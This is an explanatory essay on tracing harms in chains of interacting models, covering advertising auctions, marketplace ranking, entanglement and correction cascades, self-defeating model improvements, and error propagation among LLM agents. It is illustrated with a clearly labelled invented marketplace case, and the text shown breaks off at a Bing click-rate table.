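# Tracing a harmful outcome to its source in chains of interacting models

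## What a chain of models is and what it means to blame one part

A chain of models, also called a pipeline, is several models connected so that the output of one is an input of another. Online marketplaces and advertising systems use such chains, and developers now also build them out of language models that send each other text. When a chain does harm, for instance by removing an honest shop from a marketplace, people usually want to know which part was responsible. This question can mean several different things, and one natural version of it has no single answer.

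### Three ordinary chains

Marketplaces commonly predict which listings or sellers will cause trouble and use those predictions to decide what to show first. Meta's *Facebook Marketplace AI system* is a public description of how Facebook ranks its listings. A first stage passes on around 1,000 listings. Several models then predict what the user will click, save or ask about, and "integrity processes" push down fraudulent listings before the final sort.

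Airbnb's engineers have published the formula for a similar chain. In *Predicting Potential Customer Support Needs and Optimizing Search Ranking*, Kim, He and colleagues (2025) trained a model to estimate the probability *p* that a booking would lead to a call to customer support. They added one term, α log(1 − *p*), to the existing ranking score, where α sets how much the prediction counts. A home with *p* = 0.02 loses about 0.02α, and a home with *p* = 0.30 loses about 0.36α. The version they launched cut bookings that needed support by 3.7% without reducing bookings overall. Given one booking that led to a support call and one that didn't, the model scored the first higher only about 73% of the time. A fairly weak model can therefore still improve a chain, though some hosts presumably rank lower because of its mistakes.

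Search advertising works in a similar way. The advertiser pays per click, so the search engine has to estimate how likely a click is. In the auctions that *Calibrated Click-Through Auctions* (2021) analyses, the auctioneer ranks bidders by their value per click multiplied by their estimated click rate. A bidder who offers $2 with an estimated rate of 3% is worth 6 cents per showing and beats one who offers $1 at 5%, who is worth 5 cents. If the click model wrongly puts the first bidder's rate at 2%, that bidder drops to 4 cents and loses, even though the auction software worked correctly. *On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms* (McMahan and Muralidharan, 2012), a paper from Google, adds that adjusting the predictions also changes the future data, because the auction determines which ads people see.

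The newest kind of chain consists of agents, which are language models that take actions in steps by calling tools or sending messages. One agent often acts on another's report. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs of such systems. In ten of them, the failure began when a manager agent gave its team a garbled or substituted task description, so the team worked on something other than what the user had asked for.

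A component is one model, agent, data source or piece of software in the chain. An upstream component produces what a downstream component reads. A feature is one input variable of a model, and it may be another model's score, as when Airbnb's ranking uses its trouble prediction. Entanglement means that changing one model changes how others behave. A feedback loop exists when a model's output affects data that it or another model later learns from or reads, as in the ad auction. An agent system's log records its messages, actions and tool results in order.

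### Three questions that people merge

Asking which part is to blame can mean asking which component erred. Answering that requires a standard for what the component should have produced. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) illustrates this with a tax program whose three modules compute income, compute deductions and write the return. Each module's output is right or wrong given its input. If the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the income module is at fault, not the deductions module.

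They contrast this with a system that writes captions for photographs. One model lists the objects in the picture, a language model writes 500 candidate sentences, and a ranking model picks the best. For a photograph with no blender in it, the system produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The object detector listed a blender with low confidence, the language model built an odd sentence around the word, and the ranking model picked that sentence despite the doubtful object. Each model did its job poorly, but none broke a specification, because there wasn't one. People use machine learning for captions because nobody can write down the rules for a correct caption.

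A separate question is which change would have prevented the harm, and experiments can help answer it. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), whose *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* is the source of the caption example, simulated fixes by having people correct one component's output and then running the rest of the system on the correction. The results can point to a component other than the one that erred. In one case, the detector had wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear. When people corrected the list, the caption got worse, apparently because the language model gave a low probability to a bear wearing glasses and added a person to wear them.

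The same gap appears in agent systems. Researchers define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned a failed run into a success. For 88 of their runs, Wang and colleagues compared the decisive step, as labeled by humans, with the step where the error first entered. The two matched in 40 runs, but in 37 the error had entered earlier, usually as a wrong assumption in a plan that the decisive step then acted on. A language model located the entry points and no human has checked a sample, so some of the disagreement may be noise. But the two steps can also differ because a run can sometimes recover from a bad assumption at a later step.

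Another question is which people or firms must answer for the harm. Suppose a marketplace buys its fraud scores from a vendor and the vendor's model errs. The marketplace still suspended the account, and it may have to explain the decision, restore the account or pay compensation, regardless of what it can legally recover from the vendor. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists attribution across agents as an open problem that matters "both for debugging and for governance". An engineer debugging the system mostly wants to know what to change, while a regulator also wants to know whom to hold accountable, so a method that helps one may be no use to the other.

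### How errors add up

Suppose three components are each right 95% of the time, and any single error ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the chain is right with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 85.7%.

The assumption that errors are independent matters. Suppose each of the three components errs on 50 of 1,000 cases. If no two err on the same case, 150 cases go wrong and the chain is right 85% of the time. If all three err on the same 50 cases, the chain is right 95% of the time. In general, for components with error rates *e*₁ to *e*ₙ, the chain's success rate lies between 1 − (*e*₁ + … + *e*ₙ), or zero if that is negative, and 1 minus the largest single error rate. With twenty steps at 95% each, independence gives 0.95²⁰, or 36%, but the possible range is 0% to 95%, so you can't estimate the chain's success rate well from the accuracy of its steps unless you know how their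 errors overlap.

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concludes that an agent's failure rate probably falls as a task proceeds, which makes agents better at very long tasks than a constant rate would predict. He has changed his mind since *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human explained how agents did on a set of research-engineering tasks. Under that model, an agent that succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks succeeds at a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

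Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *APIFlow-Bench*, giving models sequences of up to 20 connected jobs on simulated web services, as well as each job on its own. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single jobs. If its errors were independent, it would have passed about 35% of the 20-job sequences, but it passed 72.7%. Wan and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the test checks only the final job and the earlier steps it depends on, so some intermediate mistakes don't affect the result. The second is that a model that handles the early jobs in a given simulated service tends to handle the later ones too, so its errors cluster. Across 19 models, the pass rate still fell from 93% on single jobs to 74% on 20-job sequences, even after the researchers excluded the sequences that no model could pass.

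The simple arithmetic also assumes that every error is fatal, and often it isn't. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish three things a downstream agent can do: pass on an upstream error, correct it, or override a correct answer with a wrong one. Say the upstream agent is right 95% of the time, and the downstream agent corrects a share *c* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of the right ones. The final success rate is then

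0.95(1 − *s*) + 0.05*c*.

With *c* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.01, this comes to 97%, better than the upstream agent alone. But right answers are nineteen times as common as wrong ones, so the downstream agent helps only if *c* is more than nineteen times *s*. Adding a downstream agent to check an already accurate one can therefore easily make the results worse. If it spoils 5% of the right answers, it has to correct 95% of the wrong ones to keep accuracy the same.

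Experiments have found that errors can either lessen or worsen along a chain. In chains of three language models, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, saw a score for unsupported claims fall from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, while factual accuracy slipped from 0.789 to 0.769. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 false statements in a four-agent system for financial analysis. A checking model caught 72.0% of them at the first stage but only 50.9% at the fourth, after the agents had used the false figures to derive other numbers and then to write narrative. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, argue that agents fail on long tasks mainly because they rarely catch or reverse a single early mistake, and that the frequency of errors matters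 much less.

The final result alone won't reveal any of this. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) notes that different patterns of adopting and correcting errors can end in the same right or wrong answer.

### An invented example: sixty suspended sellers

A downstream component can also make an error worse by turning a slightly wrong number into a drastic action. The following case and all its figures are invented.

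An online marketplace runs three components. Model A scores sellers for fraud risk. Model B ranks listings, using A's score as a feature. Agent C reviews accounts using A's score and each seller's recent sales, and can suspend a seller. One month, A wrongly scores a group of honest sellers as risky. B ranks their listings low, and their sales fall. Based on the high risk scores and the sudden drop in sales, C suspends 60 honest sellers. For most of these sellers, both signs come from A's mistake, even though they look like independent evidence.

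The marketplace's engineers rerun the month with different components fixed. Fixing a component means replacing its output with what a well-working version would have produced *from the same inputs*. A fixed C can therefore still suspend an honest seller if the evidence it receives is misleading enough.

| Components fixed | Suspensions left | Suspensions removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 0 |
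| A | 5 | 55 |
| B | 20 | 40 |
| C | 10 | 50 |
| A and B | 5 | 55 |
| A and C | 0 | 60 |
| B and C | 5 | 55 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 60 |

Fixing A alone removes 55 suspensions, fixing B alone removes 40, and fixing C alone removes 50. These figures sum to 145, but C suspended only 60 sellers.

The separate counts are correct, and they add up to 145 because they include most sellers more than once. Suppose the engineers check each seller and find that 35 would have kept their accounts if any one of the three components had worked properly. Another 10 needed a fix to either A or C, and 5 needed a fix to either A or B. Only a fix to A would have saved another 5, and only a fix to C would have saved the last 5. The counts therefore include 35 sellers three times, 15 twice and 10 once.

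Engineers can avoid the double counting by applying the fixes in sequence and crediting each with the additional suspensions it prevents. The credits then sum to 60, but they depend on the order. B gets credit for 40 suspensions if it is fixed first and for none if it is fixed after A. Simple subtraction therefore can't determine how much each component caused. Formulas such as the Shapley value, which averages what each component adds over all possible orders, give shares that sum to 60, but only by adopting a rule for splitting the overlap.

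Epidemiologists also face this problem. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, explains that the shares of a disease attributed to different risk factors, taken one at a time, usually sum to more than 100%, because a heart attack attributable to high blood pressure is often attributable to high cholesterol as well. Wensink, Westendorp and Baudisch (2014), in *The causal pie model*, repeat the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman's illustration that a lamp shines because of the bulb, the wire, the switch, the grid and the power source, and since each is fully necessary, the system contains "500% causality". Levine agrees with those who think dividing causation among interacting factors is meaningless, but *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes dividing it with weights that sum to exactly 100%.

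The three questions about blame have different answers in the seller case too. A clearly erred. Whether B erred is less clear, since a ranking model that pushes down risky sellers is doing what its designers wanted. Fixing A is the best single way to prevent the harm, but it leaves 5 sellers suspended. The smallest set of fixes that prevents every suspension is A together with C. The sellers' complaint is against the marketplace, even if it bought A from somebody else.

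Levine also warns that a statement about how much harm would vanish without some cause means little until someone names the intervention that would remove the cause and change nothing else. This applies to the table too. "Fix A" could mean retraining the fraud model until its scores are right, or switching it off and treating every seller as safe. Both would save the same 55 honest sellers, but switching the model off would also let the real fraudsters back in, and the table doesn't include fraudsters.

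## Advertising and ranking systems, 2013–2021: how improving one model can damage others

In the invented marketplace, fixing a component never made things worse. Programmers usually expect the same of ordinary software. Fixing the income module of a tax program should make more tax returns correct. The fix might expose a mistake in the deductions module that the old bug had hidden, but, as Kästner and colleagues point out, that mistake was already there. Between 2013 and 2015, engineers at Google explained why chains of learned models often don't behave this way. In 2021, researchers at Cornell and Facebook showed that improving a model can make the models that use its output perform worse, even after engineers retrain those models.

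### Why Google's engineers stopped trusting the boundaries

*Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) described the model that supplied click estimates for Google's search-ad auctions. The engineers wanted the estimates to be calibrated, meaning that when the model predicts a click rate of 2%, about 2% of those showings lead to a click. Calibration allowed what they called a "loosely coupled" design, in which one team could work on the auction and another on the click model because both knew what the estimates meant.

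Two years later, seven of these engineers co-wrote a much more pessimistic paper, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015). It expanded a short workshop paper, *Machine Learning* (Sculley, Davydov and colleagues, 2014), which argued that machine learning makes systems easy to build quickly but hard to maintain afterwards. Programmers call the later work created by building quickly "technical debt". The basic argument starts from the same gap as the caption example. Engineers who can't write down the behavior they want from a model also can't write down a strict boundary for it to keep to. The paper draws on experience and reports no experiments, so it explains how damage can spread between models but gives little idea of how often it does.

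"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" (2015) calls the general problem entanglement and sums it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the values of one feature shift, a retrained model may change how much it relies on every other feature. Suppose a model estimates a seller's monthly sales by averaging two measurements whose errors are independent and equally large. The best weights are 50% each. Then the team behind the first measurement halves its typical error. Because the best weights are proportional to one over the squared error, they become 80% and 20%. The second measurement loses more than half its weight, although it has not changed. A later fault in the first measurement will also do more damage than it would have before, so the harm a component can do depends partly on how accurate the other components are.

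Sculley and colleagues apply the principle to much more than features, including learning settings, sampling methods and the choice of training data. One defense is to monitor each group's predictions for changes as they happen. McMahan and colleagues had built a tool for this, because a small overall gain in accuracy could hide losses in particular countries or on particular search topics.

### A corrected click rate that halves a bid

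A model can get worse when another team corrects one of its inputs. Sculley and colleagues describe an input that has been miscalibrated for a while, so the model that uses it has learned to compensate. When the other team fixes the input without notice, the model keeps compensating, and its predictions become less accurate.

Suppose an upstream model predicts a 2% click rate for a certain kind of ad, but the true rate is 1%. A downstream model that sets the bids has learned from past clicks to halve the upstream figure, so it arrives at the correct rate of 1%. A click is worth $10 to the advertiser, so the model bids 10 cents per showing. The upstream team then corrects its model to predict 1%. The downstream model still halves the figure, gets 0.5%, and bids 5 cents. If a rival bids 7 cents, the advertiser now loses auctions it used to win.

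Retraining the downstream model helps, but perhaps not immediately. Suppose its engineers retrain it ten days later on the last 30 days of data, with equal traffic each day. Twenty of those days contain the old 2% figure and ten contain the new 1%. If the model learns only one multiplier that makes total predicted clicks equal total actual clicks, the multiplier is 0.30/0.50, or 0.6.

| | Upstream estimate | Downstream multiplier | Downstream estimate | Bid per showing |
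|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 2% | 0.5 | 1% | 10 cents |
| Just after it | 1% | 0.5 | 0.5% | 5 cents |
| After retraining on mixed data | 1% | 0.6 | 0.6% | 6 cents |
| After retraining on new data only | 1% | 1 | 1% | 10 cents |

At 6 cents, the advertiser still loses to the rival. The real delay could be longer, because an ad that loses its auctions produces few new clicks to learn from.

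It's hard to say who made the mistake here. The upstream model was wrong for months without harming the bids, and the damage began the day it was corrected. Either undoing the correction or removing the multiplier would restore the 10-cent bid, so we can't identify a single source by asking which change would have prevented the harm.

Sculley and colleagues suggest freezing a copy of the input for downstream models to use until the owners of those models have checked the new version. This would have protected the bids, but the frozen copy goes stale and somebody has to maintain several versions of the same signal. Another option is to require calibrated inputs from the start. *Rules of Machine Learning*, Zinkevich's guide to Google's practices, recommends this for models that combine other models' scores, and also recommends ensuring that a higher input score never lowers the combined score.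 The second rule is sensible, but it wouldn't have helped here, because halving a number already obeys it.

Calibration can cause trouble if engineers do it in the wrong place. McMahan and colleagues describe a calibration layer that replaces a predicted click rate *p* with γ*p*^κ, where γ and κ are fitted to the observed clicks. With γ = 0.5 and κ = 1, the layer halves the prediction, as in the example. If the upstream team owns the layer and refits it with every release, downstream models receive a number with a stable meaning. A layer that a downstream team adds for itself is one more component that depends on the upstream model's current errors.

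An input can also do harm when it is not updated. Zinkevich describes a data table at Google Play, Google's app store, that had not been updated for six months. The models that used it had adjusted and still worked reasonably well, so there was no obvious failure. Refreshing the table raised the install rate by 2%.

### Correction cascades and undeclared consumers

Teams sometimes deliberately make one model depend on another's errors. When a company has a model for one problem and needs one for a slightly different problem, the quick solution is to train a small model that takes the first model's output and corrects it. Someone else may then train another model to correct the second model's output. Sculley and colleagues call this a correction cascade.

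Suppose a model predicts a 4% click rate for an ad on desktop computers, when the true rate is 5%. The phone team subtracts one percentage point from that prediction and gets 3%, which is right for phones. The tablet team adds half a point to the phone figure and gets 3.5%, which is right for tablets. If the desktop team now corrects its prediction to 5%, the phone prediction rises to 4% and the tablet prediction to 4.5%. With equal traffic on all three, the company is better off leaving the desktop error alone, because fixing it removes a one-point error from one prediction and adds a one-point error to each of the other two.

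Sculley and colleagues call this an improvement deadlock, in which improving any single component makes the whole system worse. The teams can escape by changing several models on the same day, but the desktop team must know about the other teams and get their cooperation. It's simpler to avoid the cascade, either by giving the original model device type as a feature or by accepting the extra work of a separate model.

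The desktop team may not know that the other models exist. Predictions often end up in logs or shared files, where any engineer with access can build a system that uses them without telling anyone. Sculley and colleagues call such systems undeclared consumers. They think this happens less from carelessness than because engineers with a deadline take the most convenient signal available, and nothing stops them unless the company restricts access.

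In the click-rate example, a finance team might read the old 2% predictions from a log, halve them, and use the result to forecast revenue. After the correction, its forecast would be too low because it would still be halving the predictions. The click team wouldn't have the finance team listed as a reader, and the finance team might spend weeks looking for a fault in its own model. Compilers can list which pieces of code depend on which others, but in 2015 few tools did the same for data.

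Forgotten inputs can also cause harm. Sculley and colleagues imagine a store that switches to new product numbers but keeps the old ones as a feature in its models. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers. The change looks harmless, but some predictions still depend on those numbers. The researchers recommend regularly testing the model with each feature left out in turn, so that engineers can remove the features that contribute almost nothing before they cause an accident.

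### Better models that harm even retrained ones

Retraining the downstream model is the obvious remedy in most of these cases, but it doesn't always work. It works in the click-rate example once there is enough new data. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) studies cases where retraining doesn't work, and its definition of the problem assumes that every team has already retrained its model.

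They treat a system as a directed graph. Each point is a model, and an arrow from model *v* to model *w* means that *w* reads *v*'s output. The graph has no cycles, so their analysis leaves out feedback loops. Every model has a fixed test set and a fixed loss, a measure of error for which lower is better. Suppose an upstream model *v* gives way to a new version *v*′, and engineers retrain every downstream model with the same learning algorithm as before. The update is a *self-defeating improvement* if

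loss(*v*′) ≤ loss(*v*), but loss(*w*′) > loss(*w*)

for at least one downstream model *w*, where *w*′ is the retrained version. The halved bid fails this definition, because retraining on new data eventually restores it.

To explain how such a thing can happen, Wu and colleagues split the downstream model's avoidable error into three parts. Let *R* be its actual error rate, and let *R*₀ be the lowest rate that any model could possibly reach on the task. Let *R*₁ be the lowest rate for a model that has to work from *v*'s output, and *R*₂ the lowest rate for the particular kind of model the downstream team uses. Then

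*R* − *R*₀ = (*R*₁ − *R*₀) + (*R*₂ − *R*₁) + (*R* − *R*₂).

The term *R*₁ − *R*₀ is the *upstream error*, the error due to relying on *v*. It can rise when *v*′ improves on its own test by getting worse at something the downstream model depends on. Wu and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to tell cats from dogs. It might improve by treating all dogs as alike, which would leave a downstream model with much less information for identifying dog breeds.

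The *downstream approximation error*, *R*₂ − *R*₁, is the extra error that comes from using a limited kind of model. In one of the paper's illustrations, the upstream model places each case at a point on a plane and the downstream model separates two classes with a straight line. The improved upstream model puts the points closer to their true positions, but no straight line separates the classes well in those positions.

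The remaining term, *R* − *R*₂, is the *downstream estimation error*, which comes from limited training data. A curved boundary might separate the classes perfectly, but the training algorithm may not find it with only six labeled examples.

A hypothetical example shows how the parts can move in opposite directions. Suppose the lowest possible error rate is 2%, with *R*₁ = 5%, *R*₂ = 6% and *R* = 8%, and an upstream update changes those three rates to 4%, 8% and 9%. The upstream error falls from 3 percentage points to 2, so the new output is more useful in principle. But the approximation error rises from 1 point to 4, and the system makes more mistakes.

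With two upstream models, the best version of one depends on what the other does. Wu and colleagues call the resulting loss the *upstream compatibility error*. Suppose a payments company has 100 transactions, 25 of them fraudulent. Detector U catches 10 of the frauds and detector V catches the other 15, with no false alarms. A downstream model that flags a transaction when either detector does will catch all 25. The U team then releases a better version that catches 15 frauds, but they are the same 15 that V catches, so the system now catches only 15 frauds instead of 25. Retraining the downstream model can't recover the other ten, because both detectors produce the same output for them as for honest transactions.

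Sculley and colleagues had warned that improving one model can make a system that combines several models' predictions less accurate. Such systems often work well because the models make different mistakes, so accuracy can fall if the improved model's remaining mistakes coincide with the others'. Wu and colleagues admit that their examples may look contrived, but they give a reason to expect overlapping errors in advertising. One model might predict whether people click on an ad and another whether they buy the product. A purchase can only follow a click, so the two models learn from closely related outcomes and may well make related errors.

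### The stereo camera experiment

Wu and colleagues then looked for the effect in a system like one a self-driving car might use. Two cameras side by side photograph a street. An upstream model estimates the disparity of each pixel, which is how far it shifts between the left and right pictures. Distance is a constant divided by disparity, so nearer objects have larger disparities. Ordinary code turns these estimates into a three-dimensional cloud of points, and two downstream models detect cars and pedestrians in it. The researchers tried two detector designs, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet.

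They compared two versions of the upstream model. The original was trained to minimize errors in distance, and the new one to minimize errors in disparity. The new version had a lower average disparity error, 1.21 against 1.28. The researchers trained the detectors separately on the output of each version and scored them by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the real objects with fewer false detections.

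| Detector | With original upstream model | With improved upstream model |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |

These scores are for three-dimensional boxes. All four combinations got worse when scored on a view from above, including the last, which fell from 50.49 to 48.29.

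For cars, the likely cause is upstream error. The original model had a disparity error of 1.32 within 20 meters and about 1.1 farther away, while the new one had about 1.2 at every distance. The new model was therefore more accurate within 20 meters but less accurate beyond that, and most cars in the data are fairly far away.

This can't explain the pedestrian result, because the researchers tested pedestrian detection only within 20 meters, where the new model was better. But they had trained the detectors on pedestrians at all distances. Wu and colleagues suspected that the noisier data on distant pedestrians made it harder for the detectors to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they trained only on nearby pedestrians, the detectors scored higher with the new upstream model than with the old one, at 34.20 against 30.53 for Point-RCNN and 46.14 against 44.10 for Frustum PointNet.

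This is a good diagnosis because it shows that the fault lay in how the downstream model learned and that changing this could remove it. But the change only partly fixed Point-RCNN, whose score of 34.20 is no higher than the 34.42 it had reached with the original upstream model and the full training set. Someone running that system would have made two changes and ended up about where they started, while with Frustum PointNet they would have gained three points.

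It is also unclear whether the upstream model improved. Its disparity error, which it was trained to minimize, was lower than the original's, but the original might well have had lower distance error. I don't think this undermines the result much, because real teams also have to choose a measure, and it may not be the one that downstream teams need. It does mean that the experiment partly shows the effect of choosing the wrong measure.

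The drops in car detection are only about one point, and Wu and colleagues report them without a margin of error. *Exploiting the Availability-Continuity Trade-off in Imperfect Retraining of Machine Learning Systems* (Wang and Machida, 2025) reports a repeat of the car half of the experiment with a finer version of the score. The detection score fell from 44.75 to 42.62, and the three other measures also fell by about two points or more. This makes chance a less likely explanation, although the repeat used the same data and the same kinds of model.

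Another experiment used a chain that sorts posts from the Chinese social network Weibo into eight topics. Replacing the upstream language model with a better one raised upstream accuracy from 86.9% to 87.3%, but the retrained downstream model's accuracy fell from 92.4% to 92.1%. Downstream accuracy on posts about crime fell much further, from 91.7% to 86.0%, even though the upstream model had become slightly better at recognizing them. Accuracy improved on five of the other topics. A team that checked only overall accuracy would probably have shipped the update.

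### What retraining costs

Retraining all the models together, so that the downstream model's errors also adjust the upstream model, would avoid some of these problems. Wu and colleagues list reasons companies often can't do this. An outside provider may own the upstream model, or the training data may sit in different data centers. Some models must be updated every few hours, while others are too expensive to retrain that often. When hundreds of models use an upstream model's output, joint retraining would also have to balance their conflicting requirements.

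Models in a chain can be partly trained together. *Mosaic* (2026), a paper by engineers at Meta, describes training an upstream model of users alongside a copy of one downstream ranking model. This consistently made the upstream output more useful for that part of the product, even when the upstream data stayed the same. But the engineers have to choose which downstream model to copy.

*Lightweight Ranking Heads* (2026) gives a different reason why separate retraining is slow. When engineers add a new prediction to an upstream ranking model, they can't measure its full effect until they have retrained the downstream model to use it and deployed both. The downstream model needs logged predictions to learn from, and dozens of other experiments are competing for the same traffic.

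The problem is especially bad with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent users or items. A recommender often scores a pair by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing the results. Rotating every list in the same way leaves these scores unchanged, so two training runs can produce equally good embeddings whose individual numbers are unrelated. A downstream model trained on the old numbers then gets meaningless inputs, even though the recommender works as well as before. *Orthogonal Low Rank Embedding Stabilization* (2025) proposes transforming each new set of embeddings so that its dimensions keep the same meaning.

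*A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) reports that moving every downstream model to a new version can take months or even quarters. Its remedy is to publish each new embedding, *E*ₖ, along with a copy linearly transformed to resemble the previous version, *E*ₖ₋₁. Tests with live traffic showed no loss from using the transformed copy. Downstream teams can then retrain when it suits them, though they presumably get little of the new version's benefit until they do.

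Given these drawbacks, it may be better to delay retraining a slightly degraded upstream model while the final output is still good enough. Wang and Machida compared this cautious policy with one that retrains the upstream model whenever that model's performance drops. In most of the settings they modeled, retraining promptly kept the service up to standard more of the time, while the cautious policy gave longer stretches without a failure. They had to assume the key probabilities, including a 25% chance that retraining the upstream model breaks a downstream model that was working.

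### No specification to judge a model by

Kästner and colleagues trace all of this to the missing specifications that made the caption system's errors so hard to assign. Even when everyone agrees on the right answer to a single case, nobody expects a learned model to get every case right. An accuracy of 30% may be welcome on a hard problem, while 99% may be merely acceptable on another. Engineers therefore ask whether a model is accurate enough for its purpose. A model that is accurate enough on its own may no longer be when they connect it to another model, because its accuracy doesn't show which cases it gets wrong.

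In the click-rate example, blame depends on what the two teams had agreed about the upstream score. If they had agreed that it was a calibrated probability, the upstream team had been breaking the agreement for months, until it corrected the score. If they had agreed that the score's meaning wouldn't change without notice, the correction broke the agreement. If they had agreed on nothing, each team can reasonably blame the other.

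Calibration is one of the few guarantees about a learned model that people can state precisely and check, and Wu and colleagues suggest it as a way of limiting the damage from updates. But it is a weak guarantee. A model that predicts the average click rate for every ad is calibrated overall, yet its predictions don't distinguish good ads from bad ones. Calibration also concerns averages, so it can't establish that any single prediction was wrong, and a person harmed by one decision usually wants to know about that decision.

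Kästner and colleagues largely accept that ordinary software isn't so tidy either. Most programmers work from informal descriptions or none at all, and separately built functions have long interfered with each other. Telephone engineers met this problem in the 1990s, when call forwarding and call waiting each tried to handle the same call to a busy line. Kästner and colleagues still see a difference, because people can usually write a specification for ordinary software once a dispute arises and use it to assign blame.

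They think engineers should expect interference and decide in advance how to resolve it. In a self-driving car, several components may suggest different speeds, and the car can take the lowest. This kind of rule limits the harm without anyone having to work out which component was wrong. But it depends on knowing whether a higher or lower value is safer, and for a bid or a search ranking, often neither is.

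### Catalogues of models

To work out which model caused a problem, engineers first have to know which models they have. In 2013, McMahan and colleagues kept an index of thousands of input signals and the hundreds of models that used them. When a team retired a signal, the index showed who still depended on it. When a better version of a signal appeared, the owners of models that used the old one could get an alert to try it.

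Instagram runs more than 1,000 models, according to an account Meta published in May 2025. They select posts, order comments, identify important notifications and suggest whom to tag. Each of these jobs may use several layers of models, with those that need less computation narrowing the options for those that need more. Engineers also constantly run experimental versions alongside the main models. Teams that kept lists of their models each kept their own, so when something went wrong, the engineer on call had to find a model's owner and ask what the model did and how important it was. An engineer can switch off a faulty experiment and send its traffic back to the main model, but the main model has to keep running.

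Meta's solution was a central registry that records each model's purpose and importance. It also tracks whether each model is "stable", using two measures for each of the model's predictions. One is the ratio of predicted to observed clicks, which should be close to 1. The other compares the model's errors with those of a model that always predicts the average rate. If any prediction leaves its healthy range on either measure, the whole model counts as unstable. Meta reports that teams found problems they hadn't noticed before.

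In the click-rate example, this kind of check would catch the problem but might lead people to investigate the wrong model. The correction moves the upstream ratio from 2 to 1 and the downstream ratio from 1 to 0.5. The check therefore raises an alert for the bidding model, which nobody has changed, just as the upstream model reaches a perfect score. Sculley and colleagues recommend passing upstream alerts on to downstream teams, but here the upstream team has improved its model and may not think to send a warning.

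A record of which models use the output of which others would help more. In May, Netflix (2026) described one called the Model Lifecycle Graph, which links datasets, features, models and experiments. According to Netflix engineers Sali, Kumar and Elamurugu, the company's model registry previously did not record which experiments used a model, and its data pipeline software did not record which models were downstream. Engineers can now look up every model that uses a given feature and the team that owns each model. If a recommendation model starts doing badly, they can trace the problem through a suspicious feature to its dataset and find, for example, that the job producing the dataset has been failing. InfoQ's *Netflix Introduces ‘Model Lifecycle Graph’ to Scale Enterprise Machine Learning* (2026) describes the graph as part of a wider trend that includes similar systems at LinkedIn and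 Uber.

Netflix's engineers admit that the graph becomes less useful when source systems fail to report changes or ownership records go out of date. Undeclared consumers are probably the hardest case, since a script that reads scores from an old log file may never report to the catalogue.

Even a complete graph shows only which models use other models' outputs. The click-rate correction would not change the arrow from the click model to the bidding model. To find the leftover halving, someone would have to run the old and new scores through the bidding model and compare the bids.

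## Feedback loops, 2013–2026: when a model's output returns as data

Engineers can find the leftover halving because it is still in the bidding model. Some faults are harder to find because a model's past output has changed what people do or what data the company holds. By the time the harm appears, the company may have replaced the model version that caused it.

### Direct and hidden loops

In a direct loop, a model helps select its own future training data. An ad model that underestimates a new ad keeps it off the page, so the ad gets no clicks and the model gets no evidence of its mistake. In what Sculley and colleagues call a hidden loop, two systems influence each other through the world, for example through shoppers who respond to both.

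In the invented marketplace, suppose the engineers repair model A on March 1. Agent C still suspends some honest sellers in March because it uses recent sales, which A's bad scores depressed in February. Rerunning March with flawless versions of A and B leaves the suspensions in place, because February's sales are now a fixed input. The cause is the February version of A, which no longer runs. If the company then trains A on C's suspensions as examples of fraud, the effects of A's earlier errors return to it as training data, and it learns to treat falling sales as a sign of fraud.

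Improving one model can make another look faulty. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Booking.com, describes a shop with one fraud model at login and another at payment. Updating the login model changes which fraudsters reach the payment model. Suppose 100 fraudsters used to reach the payment page and the payment model caught 80. A better login model stops 70 of them, including 65 that the payment model would have caught. The payment model catches 15 of the remaining 30. The company now stops 85 fraudsters instead of 80, but the payment model's catch rate has dropped from 80% to 50%, although the model itself has not changed.

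### Small random changes to Bing's ad auctions

In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), Bottou, Peters and colleagues worked out how to answer "what if" questions about a system with feedback loops, using Microsoft's search engine Bing as their example. Bing could test a change on a random share of users, but each test typically took a couple of months, and engineers had to build the change first. Using logged data took less time and work but could lead to badly wrong conclusions. For 4,000 logged pages, the table gives the share on which people clicked the second ad.

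| Estimated click rate of the top ad | All pages | Pages with a low estimate for the second ad | Pages with a high estimate for the second ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 6.2% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
| 15% or more | 7.5% | 4.8% | 15.6% |

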